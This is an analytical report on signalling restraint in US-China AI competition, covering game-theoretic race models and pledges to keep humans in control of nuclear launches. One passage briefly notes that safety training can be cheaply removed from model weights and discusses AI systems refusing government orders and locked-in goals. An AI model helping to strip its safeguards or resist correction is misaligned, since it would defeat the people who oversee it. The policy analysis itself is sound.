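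Conciliatory acts also often leave even an honest sender more vulnerable. Some honest senders will therefore hold back, which makes the move less informative. If only 40% of trustworthy actors in the earlier example made the move, and exploitative ones still made it 20% of the time, belief in the sender's trustworthiness would rise to 46% instead of 63%.

The rival may also misread the motive for restraint. If Washington limited its use of military AI, Beijing might attribute this to goodwill towards China or to fear of accidents, and only goodwill would give Beijing much reason to relax about Taiwan. A state with hostile aims can exploit this ambiguity by presenting a concession on a minor issue as evidence of general goodwill.

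Going first can leave companies vulnerable as well. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on signals between AI companies, describes an industry in which even well-intentioned firms may find it too risky to adopt better practices on their own. Believable signs of cooperative intent could reduce that risk.

### When the first mover could become unstoppable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". Restraint in this narrower sense does not require the United States to slow AI development or even to avoid gaining the advantage.

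The prospect of such an advantage creates two problems for costly signals. The first is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A rival can see how the United States behaves while other countries constrain it, but needs to know how it would behave if none could. Penalties that look large today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change, either through elections or because sincere leaders feel differently once they are able to dominate.

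Their appendices present this as a game between two states. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B holds off, A gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Only an aggressive A gains from using it. B would rather go to war than have the advantage used against it.

In an example with invented numbers, each side loses 10 in a war, domination is worth 30 to an aggressive A, and both sides get 0 if A leaves its advantage unused.

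- **Sunk costs fail.** A restrained A will pay up to 10 to prevent a war that would cost it 10. An aggressive A will pay up to 40, because peace saves it 10 and then lets it win 30. Any price high enough to put off the aggressive state will have put off the restrained one long before. Installment costs fail for the same reason.
- **Tying hands works if the penalty is large enough.** With a penalty of 20 for breaking its promise, an aggressive A will promise restraint, break its word and come out 10 ahead. With a penalty of 30 or more, it has nothing to gain by breaking it. B still cannot tell which type it faces, but no longer needs to.
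- **Reducible costs need the same amount.** A could hand over a deposit of at least 30 and get it back by keeping its promise. It runs an extra risk, however, because it loses the deposit if B attacks anyway.

In most versions of the game, no signal separates the two types, because an aggressive A can do better by imitating a restrained one than by inviting a war. The exception is an aggressive A that would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty were big enough, it would refuse to promise anything and so reveal its type. Yoder reports that in models of reassurance, the greediest states tend to reveal themselves because they would rather take what they want immediately. A decisive advantage, however, gives them a reason to wait.

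In the model, the remedy is a penalty for breaking the promise that is at least as large as the gains from domination. Such a penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a breach, and foreign governments usually hold each other to promises by threatening to withhold future cooperation, which a dominant state could do without. Patell and Guest think concern for its reputation would still give a country some reason to keep its promise, since it might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, though probably not a strong enough one on its own.

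A's promise is even less credible if A's intentions might change, even when the penalty for breaking it would be enough to deter A as it is now. Suppose that B would lose 100 if A trampled it and 10 in a war. B should then refrain from attacking only if it thinks the chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive is 10% or less. In general, the threshold is the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled, so the more a government fears for its survival, the smaller the doubt that could lead it to attack. The game is a simplification, above all because preventive war always works in it. A real government would have less reason to start such a war if it doubted that the war would succeed.

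### Removing the option

If no penalty is large enough, the United States could try to make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. One version would ensure that American AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities, such as designing radically new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Another would ensure that they refused to use those capabilities, even if the American government ordered them to.

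Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply remove much of its safety training. Adversaries would also have to be confident that the United States had no secret models without the restrictions, and the United States might have to let them track large amounts of American computing power to give them that confidence. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists this tension between transparency and security among the main trade-offs of costly signalling.

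Scientific research is another way around the restrictions. A model that refuses to design weapons might still make discoveries that human engineers could turn into weapons. Preventing this could mean giving up a great deal of useful research.

A restricted AI system might help build an unrestricted successor, so Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help only with successors that carried the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to enforce such a rule over many generations. The rule might also be undesirable, because people need to be able to correct an AI system's goals, and a method for locking in respect for sovereignty could lock in something much worse.

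### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest therefore propose combining several weaker measures. Regular diplomacy would not be convincing by itself, but repeated meetings would let American officials renew their assurances and find out whether their counterparts believed them. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Even if the government could get round these rules, removing them would warn other countries. CSET's summary similarly suggests that signals can be stronger when public and private actors send them together.

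Most of the other measures concern who can decide to use force and who would know about it. The President could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Department of Defense keeps its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs and can tell only a handful of people in Congress about some of them. Patell and Guest suggest ending this option for weapons derived from AI and promising to use them only in response to aggression.

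Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike, meaning a surprise attack, nuclear or not, intended to prevent retaliation. The wording would matter, because an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, which could exclude such a strike. Oversight of covert action also has gaps, since a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders under some conditions.

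None of these measures would physically stop a determined government. Some could also backfire, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince adversaries that such weapons were nearly ready.

Three more speculative ideas would go further:

- **Escrow.** The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. It could keep AI chips in another country, for instance, and use them remotely, while the host retained the power to seize or destroy them. But AI might make almost any deposit trivial, or help an aggressive United States to steal it back. Patell and Guest half-seriously suggest prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more abundant.
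- **Active shields.** These are weapons that work only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about whether an attack was under way. It would be simpler to build a missile that shut down when it entered an adversary's airspace, because it would need to know only where it was.
- **Automatic degradation.** If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets, perhaps by cutting the power to military data centres. The nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, since UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm could be disastrous.

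Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like these today, and far from obvious that it should.

### Why uncertainty helps

They conclude that reassurance is hardest when adversaries are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to trample them. A credible commitment would then take major policy changes and technical breakthroughs, and even those might not fully reassure them. But real governments will be less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against them.

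Doubts about whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would obtain it reduce the overall risk a rival sees, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose the state that will start a war only if it sees more than a 10% chance of being trampled thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage against it. If it is certain that the advantage is coming, it attacks. If it sees an 80% chance that such an advantage is possible, and an 80% chance that the United States would then obtain it, the overall risk is about 19%. American measures that cut the chance of use from 30% to 15% would bring the risk just under the threshold, whereas under certainty they would have to cut it to 10%. If the first two probabilities are instead 40% and 50%, the risk is already down to 6%, and no reassurance is necessary.

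An adversary might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would have to last only until then. Modest measures are therefore more useful than they look in the formal model, which assumes that the advantage always arrives. But news such as an American breakthrough could, within a few weeks, remove much of the doubt about whether it will arrive and leave previously sufficient assurances far too weak.

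### Is restraint an undue concession?

Patell and Guest argue that the point of restraint is to benefit the United States, in reply to Americans who would object to reassuring an adversary. A preventive war against a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won, and restraint makes one less likely. To accept this argument, one need only believe that keeping the option of destroying other countries is not worth the risk of such a war. Patell and Guest add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

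This seems right as a defence of the basic promise. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and elsewhere, so it would be giving up something it claims not to want. The promise may also have a benefit if war is unlikely. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage expects that without credible ways to show that AI development is not threatening, militaries and companies will cut more corners on safety for fear that others will take advantage of them.

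The reply is less convincing for the stronger measures, because a country that adopted them would give up more than the option of trampling others. A broad foreclosure guarantee could hold back medical research, and an enemy that learned to deceive active shields could leave the country undefended. Yet an aggressive government could most easily imitate or reverse the measures that require less sacrifice.

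The value and credibility of a promise of restraint both depend on how dangerous a lead in AI would be. Writers at AI Frontiers argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence and destroy its rivals. If they are right, rivals would have the strongest reason to strike first, so reassuring them would be worth a great deal to the United States. But the United States would also be most tempted to break its promise, so rivals would be least likely to believe it. If the writers are wrong, a promise would be easier to believe, but fewer governments would be frightened enough to need it.

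The objection is strongest when applied to what an adversary might demand next. If a country can bind itself convincingly, others can pressure it to do so, and a government that hinted at war to win a guarantee of its sovereignty might do the same to get advanced chips. Patell and Guest acknowledge this danger but leave it for future research, along with the question of how rivals could make similar commitments in return. Without an answer to the second question, an American president would have to defend a promise that bound only the United States, even if China later caught up.

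## When a rival gains by matching

A rival that thinks the first mover is holding back must still decide whether to hold back too. Game theorists describe this decision with four payoffs. A side gets R (reward) if both hold back, T (temptation) if it races while the other holds back, S (sucker) if it holds back while the other races, and P (punishment) if both race.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
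|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Race | T = 2 | P = 1 |

These are the first section's numbers with one point taken off each, which doesn't change which choice is better. Each side does better to hold back if the other holds back (3 against 2) and to race if the other races (1 against 0). Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because neither side can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that Babic and Wong (2026) retell in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. In the story, hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone.

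Raising T from 2 to 4 turns the game into the prisoner's dilemma, in which the only stable outcome is for both sides to race. The two games differ only in whether R or T is larger, that is, whether a side that knew its rival was holding back would prefer to hold back too or race.

### How much trust is enough

Let *p* be the probability, in the rival's estimate, that the first mover is really holding back. Matching is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S to the rival, and racing is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Matching pays when *p*(R − T) is greater than (1 − *p*)(P − S), which puts the threshold at:

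p* = (P − S) ÷ ((P − S) + (R − T))

P − S is how much a side loses by trusting a rival that turns out to be racing, and R − T is how much it loses by racing against a rival that was honest. In the table both are 1, so the threshold is 50%. In the previous section, a move that cynics seldom copied raised a rival's belief to 63%, which is above the threshold, but a move they often copied raised it to only 33%.

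If holding back alone is worse for the rival, say S = −1, the threshold rises to 0.67 and a belief of 63% is no longer enough. The first mover could then send a more convincing signal, or ask for a smaller step so that the rival would lose less if its trust were misplaced. If T is greater than R, the rival does better in a single round by not matching, however sure it is that the first mover is holding back.

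The first mover needs its rival to match its restraint, but the rival need not be holding back already. The first mover gets R if the rival matches, S if the rival doesn't, and P if it never makes the move. Going first is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a match is above (P − S) ÷ (R − S), which is one third in the table. So a side could reasonably go first even if it would not have trusted its rival to hold back unprompted.

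This assumes that the rival responds immediately. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study what happens when the rival takes time to notice. In their model, two firms develop a technology that could at any moment cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. The first firm to stop loses ground and remains exposed to the disaster until its rival notices and stops too.

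In one of their numerical examples, a disaster would come, on average, after one unit of time, say a year. By their formulas, stopping first is then worthwhile if the firm sees at least a 5% chance that its rival is rational and would notice instantly. If the news takes two years on average to reach the rival, the threshold is 17%. Both thresholds are low because the disaster is so near that even a small chance of stopping the rival is worth a lot.

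Faster news makes it easier for one firm to stop first, but it can undermine a plan for both to stop on the same day. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop, and it loses less by waiting if it would find out sooner. With the two-year lag, a joint stop can hold if each firm is about 9% confident in the other. Cutting the lag to 15 months raises that threshold to 11%, while the confidence needed to stop first falls from 17% to 13%.

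### What repetition changes

Repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that T = 4 and that each side will hold back until the other races and will then race forever. A side that races first gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses two in every later round (1 instead of 3). Restraint is worthwhile as long as the next round counts for at least a third as much as the present one. The next round counts for less if the side is impatient or doubts that there will be one.

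Secrecy makes this condition harder to meet. If the rival needs three rounds to notice a breach, the cheater gets the higher payoff from cheating for three rounds, and the condition holds only if each round counts for at least 69% as much as the one before.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment with language models in a repeated AI race, uses as its benchmark an evolutionary model by Domingos and Han, in which successful strategies spread. The unsafe choice beats the safe one in any single round, but over the whole race, unsafe choices make the winner more likely to suffer a setback. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most common strategy is to always be unsafe. At 60%, the most common strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent. The most common strategy is ordinary tit-for-tat, which starts safe, only at 90%. Self-interest can therefore produce restraint in this model,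 but only at a risk that few people would attribute to a real AI project.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models pacing and cites Amodei's September essay as its motivation. Two firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows.

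The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. In one example, where safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, the firms cannot sustain pacing if the effective hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Above 1, pacing is stable but all-out racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

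The middle range is again a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leader that paces while its rival races ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races too. That loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing in this model. Pacing is harder when firms can keep new AI models internal for a time, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In much of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short. The model leaves out firms' decisions about how much safety research to do. It also leaves out any concern for people outside the two firms, which would make pacing easier.

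### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that restraint might be in states' own interest for a similar reason. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, comes from KU Leuven, two other universities and the Future of Life Institute. The institute has campaigned to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

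Two states each choose to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins that way there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. Four parameters decide what each state should do:

- **The capability gap** between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage**, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all).
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, measured against the value of a safe win. A cost of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
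- **Technological uncertainty** about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. More of it makes a lead or a sprint less decisive.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four worlds. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. Trust is the stag hunt, where both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes and each state fears pausing alone. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

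The formulas in their appendix show how much the parameters matter. For two equally capable states, they put the boundaries at these costs of catastrophe:

| | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

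The two states move from Trust to Subversion when one has a lead that would win it the race 88% of the time if both behaved alike. This assumes a winner-takes-all prize, low uncertainty and the harm from catastrophe set at 2. The leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard races, accepting the risk of catastrophe, because racing against a paused leader raises its own chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It would match the pause only if the harm from catastrophe were above about 3.6.

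Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, calls Amodei's essay a "Subversion document" because it assumes that China will not stop and proposes export controls to end China's chance to catch up. He points out that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid. The formulas support him, since with a wider gap the laggard would have to expect a worse catastrophe before it would pause. But a smaller prize or more uncertainty could also end Subversion, and a laggard cut off from chips may lose the race even if it never chooses to pause.

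Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% figure, basing it loosely on surveys of AI researchers. In their model, each state moves once and chooses between only two policies. When both states "pause", one of them still wins the race, but safely, so the policy is milder than its name suggests. We also cannot tell from the model which world the United States and China are in. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, the team grants that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. The paper's evidence that fear of catastrophe is rising is mostly open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, none of which stopped anyone from building AI.

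### Does a close race call for more restraint or less?

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that near-equal rivals should race less. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning might reasonably run. If both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should. Goldstein and Salib therefore see the release of a strong model by the Chinese company DeepSeek as a reason for Washington to cooperate.

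In formal models, closer races are more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the teams mind losing to each other. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If its lead falls to 0, it chooses a safety level of 0 and disaster is certain.

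Goldstein and Salib ask what two equal rivals would gain from an agreement, while Armstrong and colleagues calculate what teams will do without one. The Leuven formulas cover both questions. In the winner-takes-all example, a joint pause is stable between equals once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 1.6, but with the 88% lead the loss has to exceed 3.6. Above 3.6, however, a joint pause is the only stable outcome for the unequal pair, while the equal pair could get stuck racing at any loss up to 8.9. Equality makes joint restraint easier to keep but harder to begin, which is a good argument for one of two equal rivals to move first.

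Goldstein and Salib also discuss races with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. They say this model would fit if AI began to speed up its own development, and that the side already ahead should then race harder. They still think equal rivals have little to gain from the first few steps, since each can match the other's. That is less reassuring if a few steps are enough to start recursive self-improvement.

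Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows either team's capability, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each team knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions. Halving the enmity lowers the 42% to 23%.

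In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms find it easier to pace when they can see each other's work. Those firms can punish a rival that cheats, whereas the teams in the older model choose once and cannot respond to what they learn. Knowing whether a rival has slowed down can help prevent a race, even though knowing how strong it is can provoke one. A first mover might do best to prove that it has stopped without revealing how far it had got, though outsiders may struggle to confirm that it has stopped without learning something about its progress.

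### Which game is it?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe AI competition as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that many skeptics of restraint see. They accept the premises of those who want to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. They argue that on those premises a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate.

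*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the dispute as a calculation. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and loss of control −9, and let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it, where neither side would want to cheat if it were sure the other would hold back.

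However, a side would need almost complete confidence in its rival when *q* is just over 10%. This trust threshold falls to 63% when *q* is 15% and to 44% when *q* is 20%. Leaving the prisoner's dilemma therefore does little to help two suspicious rivals unless they think the danger is well above the crossover.

The opposing case is that too much is at stake for restraint. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at every kind of task). He expected any arms-control agreement to be extremely unstable because each side could easily break out of it. The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and keep it unused as a deterrent, but on the safety advocates' own view, building such an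 AI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back while its rival cheated would have no way to retaliate.

The post replies that the fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't affect the choice between joining a restrained rival and overtaking it. This is correct, but the fear does raise the trust threshold. If defeat is as bad as loss of control (scored −9 instead of −1), the confidence needed at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 80%. Ash's point also rules out repetition as a remedy, because a side that has lost for good cannot punish the winner in the next round.

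A larger prize for winning, unlike a greater fear of losing, can change whether a rival gains by matching restraint. One reader of the post observed that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly might be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who valued winning as highly as they feared loss of control would prefer to overtake a restrained rival unless the risk of losing control was above 50%.

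Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have worked on both sides of the question. The title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* gives one answer, though Roussel and colleagues describe the paper's model as a bridge between the two views. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends his own model to include shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

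Babic and Wong also conclude that the competition is a stag hunt, but for different reasons. They argue that more than one country can benefit from AI models, since anyone can run DeepSeek's openly released ones, and that both countries gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes in a crisis. This argument is persuasive about ordinary commerce, but less so to someone who believes that the first superintelligence will decide the whole competition.

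What the players believe matters more than who is right. Sinha quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, saying of a Chinese lead in AI that "nothing else would matter". If a government really believes this, it is close to the winner-takes-all end of every model here. Company leaders have spoken differently. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* begins with Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, being asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so," and Amodei agreed. If they meant it, R is greater than T for both of them, and their companies are in a stag hunt. But no such pause was on offer, so their answers didn't commit them to anything.

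### When there are more than two

A company that wants to match a rival's restraint usually has other rivals too. Suppose that if even one company races, every company that held back gets S. With the payoffs from the first table, a company should hold back only if it sees at least a 50% chance that all the others will. If it has four rivals and treats their choices as independent, it must be 84% confident in each. Being 63% confident in each, which was enough with one rival, gives only a 16% chance that all four will hold back.

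Armstrong and colleagues find that extra competitors usually increase the danger. In the example above, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% when nobody knows any team's capability, and from 42% to 67% when everyone knows every team's capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because weak teams are then the ones that cut corners, and they are less likely to win against a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory, which would have to stay at the frontier for either country to stop worrying about the other's secret projects.

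The assumption of independent judgments may be too pessimistic, because companies watch one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that one of their arguments for two firms extends to any number. Once the technology is so dangerous that a firm would stop if it were the only one still racing, one of the last two firms can stop, knowing the other will follow. The same reasoning then applies to the last three firms, and so on up to all of them. This requires every firm to see every stop immediately and to be sure that all the others are rational. The argument fails if even one firm would race whatever the danger.

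How much damage a holdout does depends on how close it is to the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the danger comes from the most advanced firm, so a follower can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. The leader can sometimes wait for the follower, provided that the two then pace their development together. A leading company may therefore need matching restraint only from the few rivals that could overtake it while it waits, though it needs this from all of them.

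## Human control of nuclear launch decisions

Some kinds of restraint are so easy to match that a rival hardly needs to trust the state that goes first. A president who keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons for himself loses little, even if the other side gives its own decision to a machine. For the same reason, rivals learn very little from a promise to keep humans in control. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made that promise in some form. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet the American group Arms Control Association last reviewed in July 2026, covers all but Israel and North Korea.

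### The promises of 2022

In January 2021 an American advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The earliest national promise on the Arms Control Association's list is Britain's, made in its defence AI strategy of June 2022. Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems, and strongly encouraged other nuclear-armed states to make similar commitments.

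A month later, Britain, France and the United States made the promise together in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states. They said they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. They called this "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account nothing was changing. They also told Russia to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric", which probably made Moscow less likely to see the promise as a friendly gesture.

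In October, the Biden administration repeated the promise in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), saying the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches. The next paragraph lists confidence-building measures, such as aiming missiles at the open ocean from day to day and loading each land-based missile with only one warhead, but leaves out human control. The administration seems to have thought of human control first as a safety practice at home, and only later as something to offer a rival.

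### The clause that disappeared

On 16 February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the US State Department released a Political Declaration on military AI. DefenseScoop reported in *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* that the department hoped other nations would sign. One clause repeated the working paper's promise almost word for word but applied it to states in general. The Washington Examiner, in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, called this clause a cardinal proposal.

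The clause had been removed by November. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, and the number soon reached 47, according to Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The declaration's ten measures cover matters such as testing, training, legal review and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, but none concerns nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, comment on every measure without mentioning the missing clause, although Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration. The drafters may have seen little point in asking dozens of countries without nuclear weapons to commit to human control of launches. But removing the clause also meant that a state could endorse the declaration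 without taking any position on nuclear launches.

### Asking China and Russia to match

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," according to Fox News. He said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, and that it would be particularly welcome among the five nuclear-weapon states, The News International reported. This roughly followed Osgood's procedure, since the United States had already announced its own policy without conditions, waited, and then invited China and Russia to respond.

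The previous November, American officials had proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid dangerous encounters in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that China had given no substantive response to any of these proposals and had declined a second meeting. The Pentagon expected China's arsenal to grow from 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030.

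Each government wanted the other to adopt a promise that it had already made itself. China's was its long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that she knew of a Chinese proposal on no first use, but questioned how the pledge fitted with the growth of China's arsenal.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May to talk about the risks of AI. The day before, an American spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority. According to the American summary, the two sides discussed their approaches to AI safety, and the United States complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on computer hardware exports. The talks produced no promise about nuclear launches.

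The missing clause reappeared in September in a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. Participating governments called it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the text, but China did not sign it, according to Fortune (2024). The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* cites experts who thought China had already signalled to the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but was avoiding direct official statements on the matter.

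### The Lima sentence

Two months later, Beijing made such a statement. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House's summary (2024), endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sentence doesn't mention AI, but it is clearly about AI because it comes between a sentence on making AI systems safer and one on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

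An official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*. Beijing therefore publicly endorsed the promise, which would otherwise have been only an American claim about a private conversation. The two summaries otherwise differed in emphasis. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the Chinese one unusual for how directly it attributed remarks to Xi. It thought the American one mostly repeated the summary of the leaders' previous meeting, a year earlier at Woodside in California, with the nuclear sentence as the notable exception.

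Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the sentence to reporters that day, according to a White House transcript. "You need to start somewhere," he said, calling human control a straightforward principle to build from. He worried about the longer-term risk that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI would be able to agree on almost nothing in either field. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

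A reporter pointed out that China had refused to sign in Seoul and asked what had changed. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Beijing's decision-making. Asked again whether the Chinese position had moved, he replied that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one. He said "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

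### What each side gave up

As far as outsiders know, neither government gave up anything it wanted. The United States had been making a broader promise since 2022 and had described that promise as existing policy. Sullivan saw no imminent Chinese plan to automate a launch. Leaders also have selfish reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves. A leader who wanted to start a nuclear war would want to choose when, and a cautious leader would fear a machine's mistake.

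The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore very close to 1. Suppose that 98% of trustworthy governments would affirm human control, and 95% of exploitative ones. A rival that was 30% confident that a government was trustworthy should be less than 31% confident after it affirms human control, but only about 15% confident if it refuses. A promise that is very easy to make can thus provide almost no reassurance, even though refusing to make it reduces trust. China's refusal in Seoul was probably less damning than this example suggests, since a government can dislike a document for reasons unrelated to its plans for nuclear weapons.

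The Chinese step may have been a response to the earlier American one. Dean had publicly asked for it six months before China affirmed the same principle. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes this as the first time China had made the statement. Without the 2022 declarations, American diplomats would have been asking for something their own government had not yet promised.

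China's refusal in Seoul suggests other causes, however, since Beijing could have signed there if the American example had been enough. The Lima statement was narrower, covering only the decision and not the actions that inform it or carry it out. Its form was also more flattering, because Xi was one of two leaders making a joint statement, while in Seoul China would have been one of many countries joining a text that Washington and its allies supported. An agreement between equals may also have avoided the resistance to American proposals that Tong Zhao describes.

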